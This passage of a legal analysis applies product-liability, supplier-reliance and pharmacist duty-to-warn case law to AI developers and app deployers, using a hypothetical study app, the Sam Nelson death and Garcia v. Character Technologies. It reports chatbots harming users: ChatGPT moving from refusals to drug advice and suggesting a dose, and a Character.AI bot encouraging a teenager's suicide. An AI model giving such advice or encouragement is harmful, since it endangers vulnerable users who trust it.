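A strong reply for the developer is that it may serve thousands of businesses and has no list of their users, most of whom have no relationship with it. It also doesn't design the apps' screens or advertising. If it had to study every app before allowing access, large companies with compliance departments would cope, but a small firm might wait weeks or give up. Some of the products lost this way would have helped the same vulnerable people the vetting was meant to protect.

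Older decisions support much of this. In *Groll v. Shell Oil* (1983), a California court refused to make a chemical supplier responsible for warning people who used its product as lighter fluid, because another company had repackaged it. The court said that requiring suppliers to monitor other companies' packaging would be "an onerous burden". Comment n goes further, saying modern life would be "intolerable" if people could not rely to some extent on others to do their duty.

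This is a good argument against making developers approve every app, but a weak one against asking about the product. OpenAI's past practice also complicates the argument. According to the change log in its usage policies, customers had to wait for OpenAI's approval after submitting an app for review until October 2022, and had to register their applications until November 2022. OpenAI then switched to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. A claimant would say that OpenAI had proved review was feasible. OpenAI could reply that a process designed for the market of 2022 would not work today, and that monitoring catches problems an application form would miss.

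OpenAI's current policies still require prior approval for platforms that give other businesses direct access to its models, though not for ordinary apps that use a model for their features. OpenAI also considers the customer, the proposed use and the safeguards before granting exceptions to some of its rules. A developer could similarly review apps for children in advance without reviewing every other customer.

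Small firms would have little reason to object to a short question at sign-up. They may benefit most from the information that follows, because they usually cannot bargain for it. Norhashim notes that deployers with few developers to choose from may face "take it or leave it" contracts.

### What would make reliance reasonable

Courts have not drawn up a checklist for AI developers. The reasoning in *Webb* and *Hoffman v. Houghton* suggests that a developer would have a good defence if it could prove most of the following:

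- It asked what the customer was building and whether minors, patients or other vulnerable people were likely to use it, and kept the answer.
- It sent the customer a notice of known failures relevant to that product, explained how to deal with them, and updated the notice when the model changed.
- It obtained evidence that the customer had tested the finished app for those failures. For a small firm, a page of results might be enough. OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services for "unsolicited safety testing", so a developer with a similar clause should make clear that customers may test their own apps.
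- It monitored traffic for signs that the customer had given a false answer or ignored the notice.
- It acted when it learned of a serious problem, by requiring a correction or suspending access, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear.

The intake question and the specific notice are the most important, because without them the developer has little evidence that it warned the customer or actually relied on it. Monitoring is more awkward legally, because a developer that watches its customers may learn things that make it unreasonable to keep relying on them. The solvent suppliers benefited from not knowing that Gotham was careless. *Webb* reduces the incentive to avoid such knowledge, since a court will also consider what a reasonable supplier would have known.

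### The defence in the study app case

The developer's terms did not mention medicines, so the developer gave no adequate warning of the danger unless it had separately told the firm how its model handled questions about them. The firm surely knew that chatbots make mistakes, but nothing suggests that a twelve-person company selling homework software knew, or should have known, that this model tended to approve a medicine without asking what else the user was taking.

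The developer must also have known about that tendency or been able to discover it. If careful testing before release would not have revealed it, the girl's failure-to-warn claim would fail and the developer would not need this defence.

The developer's case is also weak on reliance. The developer did not ask who the app was for, so it could not judge whether the firm was likely to warn teenagers or had any plan to do so. A court would probably reject the defence on these facts, or at least leave it to the jury.

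The result could easily be different if the developer had asked about the users, learned that they were teenagers, and sent the invented notice about medicines, and if the firm had confirmed in writing that it would block such questions but launched without doing so. The developer would then look much more like Gotham's suppliers and would have a good chance of defeating the failure-to-warn claim. The girl could still argue that the model's design was defective, because this defence covers only warnings.

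None of this would help the firm. The developer could warn that its model needed information about other medicines, but it could not warn about an antidepressant it did not know about.

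## What pharmacist cases require of whoever holds the user's facts

The firm behind the study app had the girl's antidepressant on record but did not use that information to answer her question. Pharmacists have been in a similar position since pharmacies began keeping customers' details on computers. They supply medicines that someone else chose, often with the customer's allergies and other prescriptions on screen. Courts have had to decide when that information creates a duty to warn.

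### The traditional rule

Most states that have considered the question hold that a pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly has no general duty to warn the customer about the drug.

Elaine McKee took Plegine, a potentially addictive appetite suppressant, for ten years, although the manufacturer recommended it for only a few weeks. Her pharmacists removed the printed insert containing this advice and never mentioned the risk, but her doctor had authorised every refill. The Washington Supreme Court rejected her claim against the pharmacists in *McKee v. American Home Products Corp.* (1989).

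Chief Justice Callow extended the reasoning behind the learned intermediary doctrine to pharmacists, who usually do not know the patient's history. He reasoned that pharmacists who feared liability would second-guess prescriptions, and that unnecessary warnings could frighten patients out of treatment they needed. Justice Dore dissented, writing that he could perhaps understand a delay of several months before anyone told McKee about the "few weeks" limit, but not a delay of ten years.

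Alabama limits the pharmacist's duty more strictly. In *Walls v. Alpharma USPD, Inc.* (2004), a woman blamed her daughter's medical problems on her husband's prescription scabies lotion, which she had used while pregnant on her doctor's instructions. The Supreme Court of Alabama held that a pharmacist who fills a valid, regular-looking prescription has no duty to warn anyone of the drug's risks, even foreseeable ones, unless the prescription or a law expressly requires a warning. In *Springhill Hospitals, Inc. v. Larrimore* (2008), the same court held that a hospital was not liable for its pharmacist's alleged carelessness, although a jury had awarded $4 million over a patient's death.

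Courts still apply the traditional rule. In 2019 a Washington appeals court followed *McKee* when a patient took Imodium with an antibiotic whose label warned against such products. McConnell, writing on a blog for drug companies' defence lawyers, called the ruling "unsurprising". A federal court in Florida restated the rule in 2025, according to the list of citing cases in Go Syfert's *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.*

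These decisions give an app company less protection than they first seem to. They assume a doctor has already decided that this patient should have this drug, but no doctor had approved the girl's sleep medicine. Even under *McKee*, pharmacists are expected to act on clear mistakes, including known contraindications (circumstances in which a patient must not take a drug).

Courts have gone beyond the traditional rule in response to four triggers:

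- a plain error on the face of the order
- a known risk specific to the patient
- a dangerous pattern over time
- advice that the pharmacist volunteered but left incomplete

### A prescription with no maximum dose

Patricia Riff's doctor prescribed Cafergot suppositories for her migraines, with instructions to use one "every four hours for headache", but set no maximum. The reference books that Pennsylvania pharmacists had to keep gave a limit of two per headache and five per week. During one headache that lasted almost four days, Riff followed the instructions and used at least 15. After a third migraine that summer, doctors found that she had overdosed on the drug. The overdose permanently damaged her foot.

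In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), the Pennsylvania Superior Court rejected the pharmacy's argument that its job was only to supply the medicine, a view of the pharmacist as a "shipping clerk". Expert witnesses had testified that a careful pharmacist would have noticed the missing limit and either checked that the patient knew it or called the doctor. The jury found the pharmacy more negligent than the doctor.

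The pharmacy could have seen this problem without knowing anything about Riff, because the instructions would have been dangerous for anyone. This trigger is therefore the most useful one against a developer that sees a user's question but has no record of the user.

### An allergy in the pharmacy's computer

Heidi Happel had used a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois about six times, and each time she told the staff that she was allergic to aspirin. In August 1993 her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with aspirin allergies must not take. He knew about her allergy but not that it ruled out Toradol. The pharmacy's computer listed her allergy, and the pharmacist knew that people with aspirin allergies must not take the drug. Nobody warned Happel or her doctor, and she went into anaphylactic shock.

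In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court recognised a "narrow duty to warn" when a pharmacy has information about a patient's allergies and knows that the drug is contraindicated for that patient. The court weighed the foreseeability and likelihood of the injury, the burden of preventing it, and the consequences of imposing that burden. To prevent the injury, the pharmacist needed only to telephone the doctor or tell the customer.

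The pharmacist had no memory of the incident when she testified. The court still treated Wal-Mart as aware of the allergy, which was in its system. An app company would therefore struggle to argue that it did not know a fact in its database because no employee had read it.

In *Klasch v. Walgreen Co.* (2011), the Nevada Supreme Court used a broader term, "customer-specific risk". Walgreens' computer flagged Helen Klasch's prescription for Bactrim, a sulfa-based antibiotic, because her profile listed a sulfa allergy. An employee called her, and she reportedly said she had taken Bactrim before without a reaction. The pharmacist overrode the flag. Klasch took the drug, developed a severe skin reaction and died.

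Walgreens argued that the call had satisfied any duty it owed. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether the employee had adequately conveyed the danger and whether a better warning would have prevented the death. An app that displays "You told us you take an antidepressant. Continue?" might lead to the same dispute over whether the warning was adequate, since a user could tap "yes" without learning why the question matters.

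Both courts decided only that the claim could continue, not that the pharmacy was liable. The duty also does not require a pharmacy to look for customers' susceptibilities. The Nevada court quoted *Walton v. Bayer* (2011), a federal appeals decision that requires a pharmacy to warn about particular customers' susceptibilities that it knows of "without investigation".

Patients can still use the exception. In August 2024 the New York Appellate Digest reported a ruling that a court should not have dismissed a malpractice claim alleging that a pharmacist dispensed a clearly contraindicated drug.

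### Tablets that ran out too soon

Patrick McLaughlin became addicted to propoxyphene, a painkiller, after a back injury. Over about two months in 1988, a Hooks pharmacy in Indiana supplied him with 1,072 tablets in 24 refills. At the prescribed rate they would have lasted 188 days, but he took them in 62.

In *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin* (1994), Justice Sullivan of the Indiana Supreme Court wrote that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using it unreasonably fast, until the doctor gives explicit directions. Hooks' computer showed the customer's history at that store every time he came in, so the pharmacy had already paid for most of what it needed to comply.

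The court recognised that an early refill can be sensible, such as before a trip. It also held that customers remain responsible for their own safety, and left open whether McLaughlin's addiction had made a later suicide attempt involuntary. The case matters to an app company because a series of requests can create a duty even when each request looks acceptable by itself.

### A leaflet that looked complete

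Robert Cottam took trazodone for depression. He testified that CVS gave him a short leaflet listing drowsiness as common and a few other effects as very unlikely. A longer version, which company policy required for new prescriptions, also told patients to report painful erections. Cottam developed one after his first dose and waited about 30 hours to seek help. Emergency surgery left him permanently impotent. The jury found CVS 51% at fault and Cottam 49%, which reduced his award to $357,000.

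In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted the traditional rule but still upheld the verdict against CVS. CVS generally had no duty to list side effects, but it had given Cottam a list that a reasonable patient could take as complete, so it had to provide a complete warning. A single sticker such as "take with food" would not have created this duty, because nobody would mistake it for a complete warning.

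An Illinois court had earlier reached the opposite result in a case about a leaflet that listed several side effects. It held the pharmacy responsible only for the accuracy of what it had listed. A lawyer relying on *Cottam* should therefore check whether the relevant state follows it.

The Massachusetts court also discussed two cases that seem particularly relevant to apps. In *Baker v. Arbor Drugs* (1996), a Michigan pharmacy had advertised a computer system that would detect harmful drug interactions, so it had to use that system with reasonable care. An app company that promises to remember what users tell it is in a similar position. In *Ferguson v. Williams* (1991), a North Carolina pharmacist had advised a patient about drug allergies in conversation and could be liable if the advice was wrong. An app that answers "yes" to a question about medicines resembles that pharmacist.

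### Two responsibilities for one prescription

A doctor still has a duty to the patient when the pharmacy has one too. Federal rules make this explicit for controlled substances, which are drugs the government restricts because of the risk of abuse. Under section 1306.04, reproduced in the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, the prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, and the pharmacist has "a corresponding responsibility".

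A pharmacist may have to question a suspicious prescription. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* recommends calling the prescriber and says that filling the prescription is usually appropriate if the conversation resolves every concern. The pharmacist should also pass on what the prescriber may not know, such as evidence that the patient is collecting prescriptions from several doctors.

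The Pennsylvania court took a similar approach to compensation in *Riff*. The pharmacy wanted to pass the loss to the doctor, whose mistake came first. The court refused because the medical profession had deliberately created a "safety net of overlapping responsibilities" in which each professional catches some of the others' errors.

This is a good model for an app. The deployer can be responsible for sending the facts it holds, and the developer for training its model to ask when important facts are missing. Neither should be able to defend itself by saying the other could have prevented the injury. The federal rule is only an analogy, however, since it concerns whether a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose.

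### The death of Sam Nelson

A 2026 law review essay applies the pharmacist cases to chatbots. It begins with Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California. Early on 31 May 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom, a plant-based drug, and asked whether Xanax would help with his nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous but then suggested a dose and offered more help. Nelson died hours later with alcohol, kratom and Xanax's active ingredient in his system. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026.

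Nelson had used ChatGPT for 18 months, and according to the essay, its answers moved from refusals to explicit drug advice over that time. The essay compares this with the refill pattern in *Hooks*, the kratom message with the allergy in *Happel*, and the mix of warning and dosage with the leaflet in *Cottam*. It argues that the warning may have made things worse by suggesting that ChatGPT had already taken the danger into account.

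The comparison with *Happel* is persuasive because Nelson stated the crucial fact in the same message as his question, so ChatGPT needed no stored memory to use it. A duty like the one in *Happel* would not cover the alcohol unless he had mentioned that too. *Ferguson* seems a better match than *Cottam* for the suggested dose, which was wrong advice rather than just an incomplete list.

The essay describes the pharmacist cases as a form of harm reduction, the public health approach that accepts that people will use drugs and tries to make their use less dangerous. It proposes five principles for chatbots:

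- **Targeted refusals:** decline to suggest higher doses or approve contraindicated combinations, but keep answering other questions about drugs.
- **Accurate information:** use reliable medical sources on interactions, overdose symptoms and safer use.
- **Warnings that lead to care:** explain the risk without scolding, and direct the user to help such as Poison Control.
- **Data minimisation:** keep only what immediate safety requires.
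- **Honesty about limits:** remind users that they are dealing with an AI, and admit uncertainty.

Under these principles, the reply to Nelson's question would have declined to suggest a dose, explained that nausea could itself be a sign of danger, and given contact details for Poison Control.

The cases support some of these principles better than others. The essay derives targeted refusals from *Hooks*, but the Indiana court told pharmacists to stop supplying the drug until the doctor gave directions. A chatbot usually has no doctor to consult and no drug to withhold. The essay also emphasises the counselling requirements that Congress introduced for pharmacists in 1990, which most states have extended to all patients, but these do not necessarily let an injured patient sue. In the Imodium case of 2019, the Washington court found no duty to warn under the common law or a statute.

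### Privacy and the risk of refusing too much

Companies worried about lawsuits may store every conversation to defend themselves, or refuse all questions about drugs. The essay opposes both responses. People who use stigmatised drugs often avoid doctors because they do not want a record of their drug use, and a chatbot that keeps one may lose the users who most need accurate information. The records can also create liability under health privacy laws. GoodRx paid $1.5 million after sharing prescription data with Facebook and Google, despite promising privacy.

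GoodRx got into trouble for disclosing data to other companies, which is different from keeping a medicine list to prevent a dangerous answer. The privacy argument is strongest against indefinite logs of everything a user says, and much weaker against a short list of medicines that the user can see and delete. The study app stored a fact of this limited kind.

Refusing every question could send users to forums and friends who know less. The essay acknowledges that no published study has measured how often leading chatbots refuse questions about drugs, where users go afterwards, or whether they come to more harm. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to require blanket refusals, but it also means nobody has shown that the essay's alternative produces better results for chatbot users.

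The essay argues that a chatbot, which cannot see whether someone is drunk or struggling to breathe, should be compared with the sources people would otherwise use, not with a doctor. In response to the concern that safety information encourages drug use, it cites decades of research on services such as syringe exchanges that found fewer deaths and no increase in people starting to use drugs. Those services often involve trained staff and physical supplies, so the research supports chatbots only indirectly. Neither argument would justify the answer the girl received, which contained no safety information.

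### Who the pharmacist is in another company's app

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in Nelson's case, so the essay could treat ChatGPT as a single pharmacist. The duty in *Happel* depends on knowing both that the customer has an allergy and that the allergy rules out the drug, and Wal-Mart knew both. But when a company builds an app on a model hosted by another developer, the deployer may hold the fact about the user while the information about drugs is in the developer's model.

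**The deployer holds the memory.** In the study app, the firm held the user's facts, so only it could name both medicines in the same request. It had chosen to answer health questions with a model that might have recognised the danger if the request had done so. A court should therefore treat the firm as the pharmacist for this purpose, even if the firm says it knew nothing about drug interactions.

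The firm might show that the model would have answered yes even with the full facts. The firm's failure to tell the model about the antidepressant would then have made no difference by itself. The girl's lawyer could respond that a careful firm would have tested the model, discovered this and blocked such questions. The developer would also have a more serious failure to explain.

**The developer holds the memory.** Suppose the developer stores each user's history as a hosted feature and retrieves parts of it for every reply. Like Wal-Mart, the developer then holds both the fact about the user and the information about drugs. It can connect a stored medicine with a new question by account number, without the user's name. The deployer would still be responsible for what it promises users about the feature, and for responding if it learns that the feature loses medical facts.

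When a user's facts are split between the two companies, the deployer might keep a profile that lists an antidepressant while the developer keeps a chat history that mentions an allergy. A similar problem arises when a customer uses two pharmacies, and in *Hooks* the computer covered only one store. Each company should use the facts it holds. The deployer should also make sure that the two records are combined when someone asks about medicines, because it designed the app and knows that both records exist.

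Suppose the girl's message about her antidepressant had passed through the developer's servers six weeks earlier, which it did not in the study app case. The developer might still have the text in a log kept for detecting misuse, but it might have no way to link that text to her later question. Requiring the developer to search old logs for every user would come close to the customer monitoring that the *Happel* court said it was not imposing.

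### Companies that would rather not know

A duty based on stored facts gives companies a reason to store fewer of them. Wal-Mart made this argument in *Happel*, warning that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies. The court was not persuaded, reasoning that customers who answer such questions expect the pharmacy to use the answers. The court saw no other reason for a pharmacy to ask.

An app company could argue that it differs from a pharmacist because it may store personal details to make conversations feel more natural. But users may expect it to use what they have told it, particularly if it advertises its memory. Memory's commercial value is also a reason to doubt that many companies would give it up to avoid liability.

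Pharmacies have less freedom to remain ignorant. Washington's rules already required them to keep a medication record for each patient when the court decided *McKee*. Without a similar rule for apps, a company that deletes everything would fare better under the pharmacist cases than one that keeps a medicine list and makes a mistake with it. Ordinary negligence law can correct some of this, because a careful company could still ask "What else are you taking?" without stored data.

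The second objection is that pharmacists are licensed professionals and app companies are not. The difference matters most for plain errors and patterns over time. *Riff* relied on expert evidence about pharmacists' standards, and *Hooks* compared the defendant with an "ordinarily prudent pharmacist". Building homework apps is not a licensed profession, so a court would need another standard, perhaps that of a reasonable company offering health information to teenagers.

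The objection has less force against a company's duty to complete advice it has volunteered. The Massachusetts court wrote in *Cottam* that a pharmacy can take on such a duty "like any other person or entity", and it did not require expert testimony on whether the leaflet would mislead a reasonable patient. The objection applies in part to *Happel*, where the Illinois court described a pharmacist's duty of ordinary care. But the court's reasoning about known facts and a warning that was easy to give also applies to businesses that need no licence.

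### The four triggers in the study app case

| Trigger | The firm | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error on the face of the order | Sent a question about medicines without listing any she already took | Received a question that was arguably incomplete, especially if it used the word "add" |
| Known risk specific to the user | Held the antidepressant in its database | Did not have this fact |
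| Pattern over time | None, because she asked once | None, and it might not have been able to link repeated questions to her |
| Advice volunteered but incomplete | Presented the answer to her in its own app | Supplied the model that generated an unqualified yes |

The known risk is the girl's best argument against the firm. If patients must never take the two medicines together, *Happel* is a close precedent. If the label carries only a caution, the firm could argue that *Happel* does not apply, and the girl would do better to rely on the "customer-specific risk" in *Klasch*.

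She would base her claim against the developer on the incomplete question and the answer to it. *Riff* would help her if experts agreed that a competent adviser always asks about other medicines before approving a new one. The developer could reply that Riff's prescription was dangerous for everyone, whereas many people could safely take the sleep medicine.

The unqualified "yes" supports a claim against both companies. A reasonable 15-year-old could take it as a complete answer from an app that already had a record of her antidepressant. In Massachusetts, she would also benefit from an inference that people follow adequate warnings. CVS tried to rebut this inference by showing that Cottam smoked despite the warnings on cigarette packets, but the trial judge excluded the evidence as too remote.

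The firm would have a better defence if its app had asked her about the antidepressant and she had said she no longer took it. *Klasch* suggests that a jury might still have to consider how the app asked, and whether it explained that combining the two medicines could put her in hospital.

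## When the model's developer answers for the design of someone else's app

The girl in the study app case could also argue that the app's design was defective and ask the developer to help pay for the harm. The developer would reply that the firm designed the app and that a model is only one part of it. Makers of valves, chains, car seats and Teflon have made this argument in court, and courts usually accept it.

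Section 5 of the 1998 products liability Restatement covers companies that supply a component for someone else's product. Such a supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in only two situations:

- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

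### A safe press in a dangerous production line

McArthur Davis unloaded parts from a line of Komatsu metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain on its front, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. The line's layout put a robot in the path of one beam, so the factory had to switch that light curtain off. Davis reached between the curtain's posts to remove some scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

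A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu after Davis's own expert criticised the line rather than the press itself. A federal appeals court then asked whether Tennessee law recognised the component rule. Justice Drowota, writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), answered that it did, in the form set out in section 5. A developer could make Komatsu's argument if a deployer switched off a safety filter.

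Under the official comments to section 5, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a component specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product so that the component fits, or plays a large part in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is technical advice alone. A developer that trained a special version of its model for one app, or wrote that app's system prompt, would probably meet this test, while one that published the same safety guide for every customer probably would not. Without this distinction, developers might stop helping small firms with safety for fear of being treated as co-designers of their apps.

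The main reason for protecting suppliers is that they would otherwise have to study every product that contains their parts. Their duty to warn is similarly limited. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that a supplier generally has to warn about the risks of its own part, not those of the product another company builds with it.

*The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, lists exceptions where courts have traditionally held suppliers liable, including when a component has only one use or is dangerous in most of its uses. A general model fits neither description, but a model sold only for children's companion toys might fit the first. The article supports section 5 but accepts that a supplier may lose its protection if it knows much more than its customer about the danger of a particular use. That exception could matter a great deal for AI,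 because a developer may have tested its model on thousands of health questions before selling access to a firm that has tested none.

### The allegations in Garcia

The leading attempt to apply the component rule to AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. The facts below are the complaint's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage.

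Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations were sometimes romantic or sexual. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

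In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character based on Daenerys Targaryen what it would think if he came home to it right then. The reply encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal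 to license the company's model and bring both founders back.

### The rulings on product, speech and duty

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue in May 2025.

Conway separated the app's design from its characters' words when deciding whether it was a product. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, but a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed that it had distracted a driver. Conway took the same approach to Character.AI, allowing Garcia to base product claims on the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of reporting tools, its characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

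In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a reasonable objection to the ruling on mannerisms, such as typing "uhm" in messages, but it is less convincing for age checks, which an app can carry out before a conversation starts.

Conway accepted that the companies could invoke their users' First Amendment right to receive information, but they still had to show that the model's output was speech. She thought they had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining them. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Barrett of the US Supreme Court had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model selects what to remove from a website. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech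 at that stage. Goldman thinks she was plainly wrong, since speech is stringing words together, and expected the companies to raise the point again.

The ruling on duty distinguished creating a risk from failing to protect someone from it. Garcia conceded that the companies never had custody of her son, and Conway found no authority for basing a duty to protect him on their control of the app instead. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, if they are in a position to control that risk. Conway held that releasing the app could meet this test.

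Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known of its dangers. The companies argued that Garcia should also have alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored his devices, but Conway knew of no such requirement. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Why Google stayed in the case

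Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Conway rejected one version of this argument. She reasoned that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. She compared this with a case in which a generic drug manufacturer had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make the brand-name company a supplier.

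But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". She cited Google's cloud service as evidence of substantial participation, alleging that Character.AI could not have existed as a product without the specialised chips Google provided. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged that putting such a humanlike model into the app had made the app defective and caused the death.

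The reasoning about chips is the weakest part of the ruling. A power company can be essential to a factory without helping to design what the factory makes. Conway herself cited a case in which a seat manufacturer had not substantially participated in a car's design merely by working with the carmaker on the seats. The allegation that Google helped to create the model fits the rule much more closely.

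Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim requires that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. She inferred from Google's internal research on LaMDA that it may have known. The claim also requires substantial assistance, which does not include routine business services, and she noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

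Google denied the allegations. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025). Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it "historic" that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer.

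No court decided which account was right. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks only whether the plaintiff would have a plausible claim if the allegations were true. Google could later have produced evidence that it had supplied no model, or that its engineers' concerns from 2021 had been resolved. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

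### How far Garcia reaches a developer that sells API access

Goldman worries that the ruling could make any developer strictly liable for whatever happens in an app built on its model. Developers might then stop letting other companies use their models, and small firms could no longer build on them.

The ruling is narrower than that because it depended on an unusual history between two companies, including computing services arranged for one customer and founders who had built a similar model at Google. A developer that sells the same API access to thousands of firms on standard terms has a much better argument that it did not participate in designing their apps. Aiding and abetting would be even harder to prove, since a developer that never asked about an app would rarely have actual knowledge of its defects.

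An API developer is still more exposed to liability than Google in one respect. Google denied supplying any component, but when a deployer uses a hosted model, the contract and server logs prove that the developer supplied it. The injured user can then move directly to arguing that the model itself was defective.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a model's developer is liable for the design of someone else's app. There also appears to be no widely reported suit from 2026 against a developer that only sold API access to the company behind a harmful app. Courts will therefore have to work from older cases about physical parts.

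### Teflon in jaw implants

The suppliers' strongest precedents concern a jaw joint implant. Charles Homsy, an inventor in Houston, founded Vitek to make it. One side of the implant was a thin Teflon film from DuPont. The film wore away into particles, the surrounding bone eroded, and patients were left in pain. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients across the country sued DuPont.

The Eighth Circuit's *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996) decided about 280 of these cases in DuPont's favour. Judge Bowman wrote that Teflon was safe for many purposes, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, and that Vitek alone had chosen to use it in jaw implants. DuPont could not have designed the film differently, because a different film would not have been Teflon. An implant cost at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials. Bowman thought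 that making suppliers answer for such uses, even foreseeable ones, would force them to employ experts in every customer's business.

DuPont had also warned the hospital where Homsy worked. In 1967 it told the hospital that it had not tested Teflon for medical use, and that in published studies pure Teflon implants had tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. It made the hospital sign a statement accepting responsibility. Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that he had solved the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the implant in 1983 and ordered it off the market in 1991.

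One judge dissented because DuPont knew that Vitek would use the film in jaw implants and that the film could break up there however Vitek designed the implant. He would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell the film or given better warnings. His approach would have held suppliers responsible for dangers they already knew about, without requiring them to investigate every use of their products.

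Two years later, Congress gave suppliers further protection in the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. It found that patients' access to medical devices depended on a continued supply of materials, and that most devices use materials not designed specifically for medicine (*21 U.S.C. § 1601*, 2023). Medmarc's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* explains that a supplier is not liable for harm from an implant unless it acted as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or its material failed to meet the contract's requirements. The Act also lets suppliers get out of such lawsuits quickly.

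The Act applies only to implants, so a developer cannot rely on it directly. It could help a developer persuade legislators that liability might cut off a useful supply. In court, a plaintiff could use the Act against the developer by arguing that Congress can create a special protection for suppliers when it wants one.

### Asbestos on Navy ships

Patrick O'Neil supervised equipment repairs on an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967. The work released asbestos dust from insulation, gaskets and packing around the ship's pumps and valves, and he later died of mesothelioma. His family sued Crane, which made the valves, and Warren, which made the pumps. Neither had made the asbestos he breathed in. Other companies had supplied the insulation, and the Navy had long since replaced the original gaskets and packing.

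In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers. It held that a company is not liable for harm from another manufacturer's product, even if it could foresee that people would use the two together, unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. The court applied the same policy to negligence, as the Eighth Circuit had done for DuPont, so an injured user cannot avoid these decisions simply by calling the claim negligence.

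Corrigan's reasons do not apply well to hosted models. She wrote that manufacturers generally have no continuing business relationship with one another, cannot pressure each other to make safer products, and earn nothing from each other's sales. A developer with a hosted model has a continuing contract with the deployer, can threaten to cut off the deployer's access, and may earn money from every reply the model gives.

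Two earlier California cases illustrate the exceptions. In *Tellez-Cordova*, a worker developed lung disease from the dust of metal and grinding discs. The power tools he used released no dust themselves, but their manufacturers could be liable because the tools' action produced it. In *DeLeon*, a manufacturer custom-built a bin for a food-processing site. The bin's designer visited the site but never noticed a rotating shaft above where the bin would go, and the shaft later caught a worker's arm. A developer that customised a model for a homework app without asking how the app's memory worked would be in a similar position.

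*O'Neil* would help a developer most when another company's component caused the harm. If a toy's speech recognition misheard a child, for example, the model's developer could argue that it had no duty to warn about faulty speech recognition.

The US Supreme Court took a middle position in a similar dispute, *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). The manufacturers had delivered pumps, blowers and turbines without asbestos, but the equipment needed it to work as intended, and the Navy added it later. Two veterans developed cancer. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected a duty based on foreseeability alone as too broad. He also rejected the manufacturers' argument that they never had to warn about a part they had not supplied. A manufacturer must warn about the finished product when:

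1. its product requires the added part;
2. it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

Kavanaugh limited the decision to maritime law. If courts extended it to AI, it would mostly affect deployers. An AI toy is useless without a model, so a toymaker could not escape the duty to warn parents by selling the toy "bare" and having them connect a model themselves. The rule also covers a manufacturer that knows a part will need replacing with a similar one, such as a toymaker that has to change models when a developer withdraws access.

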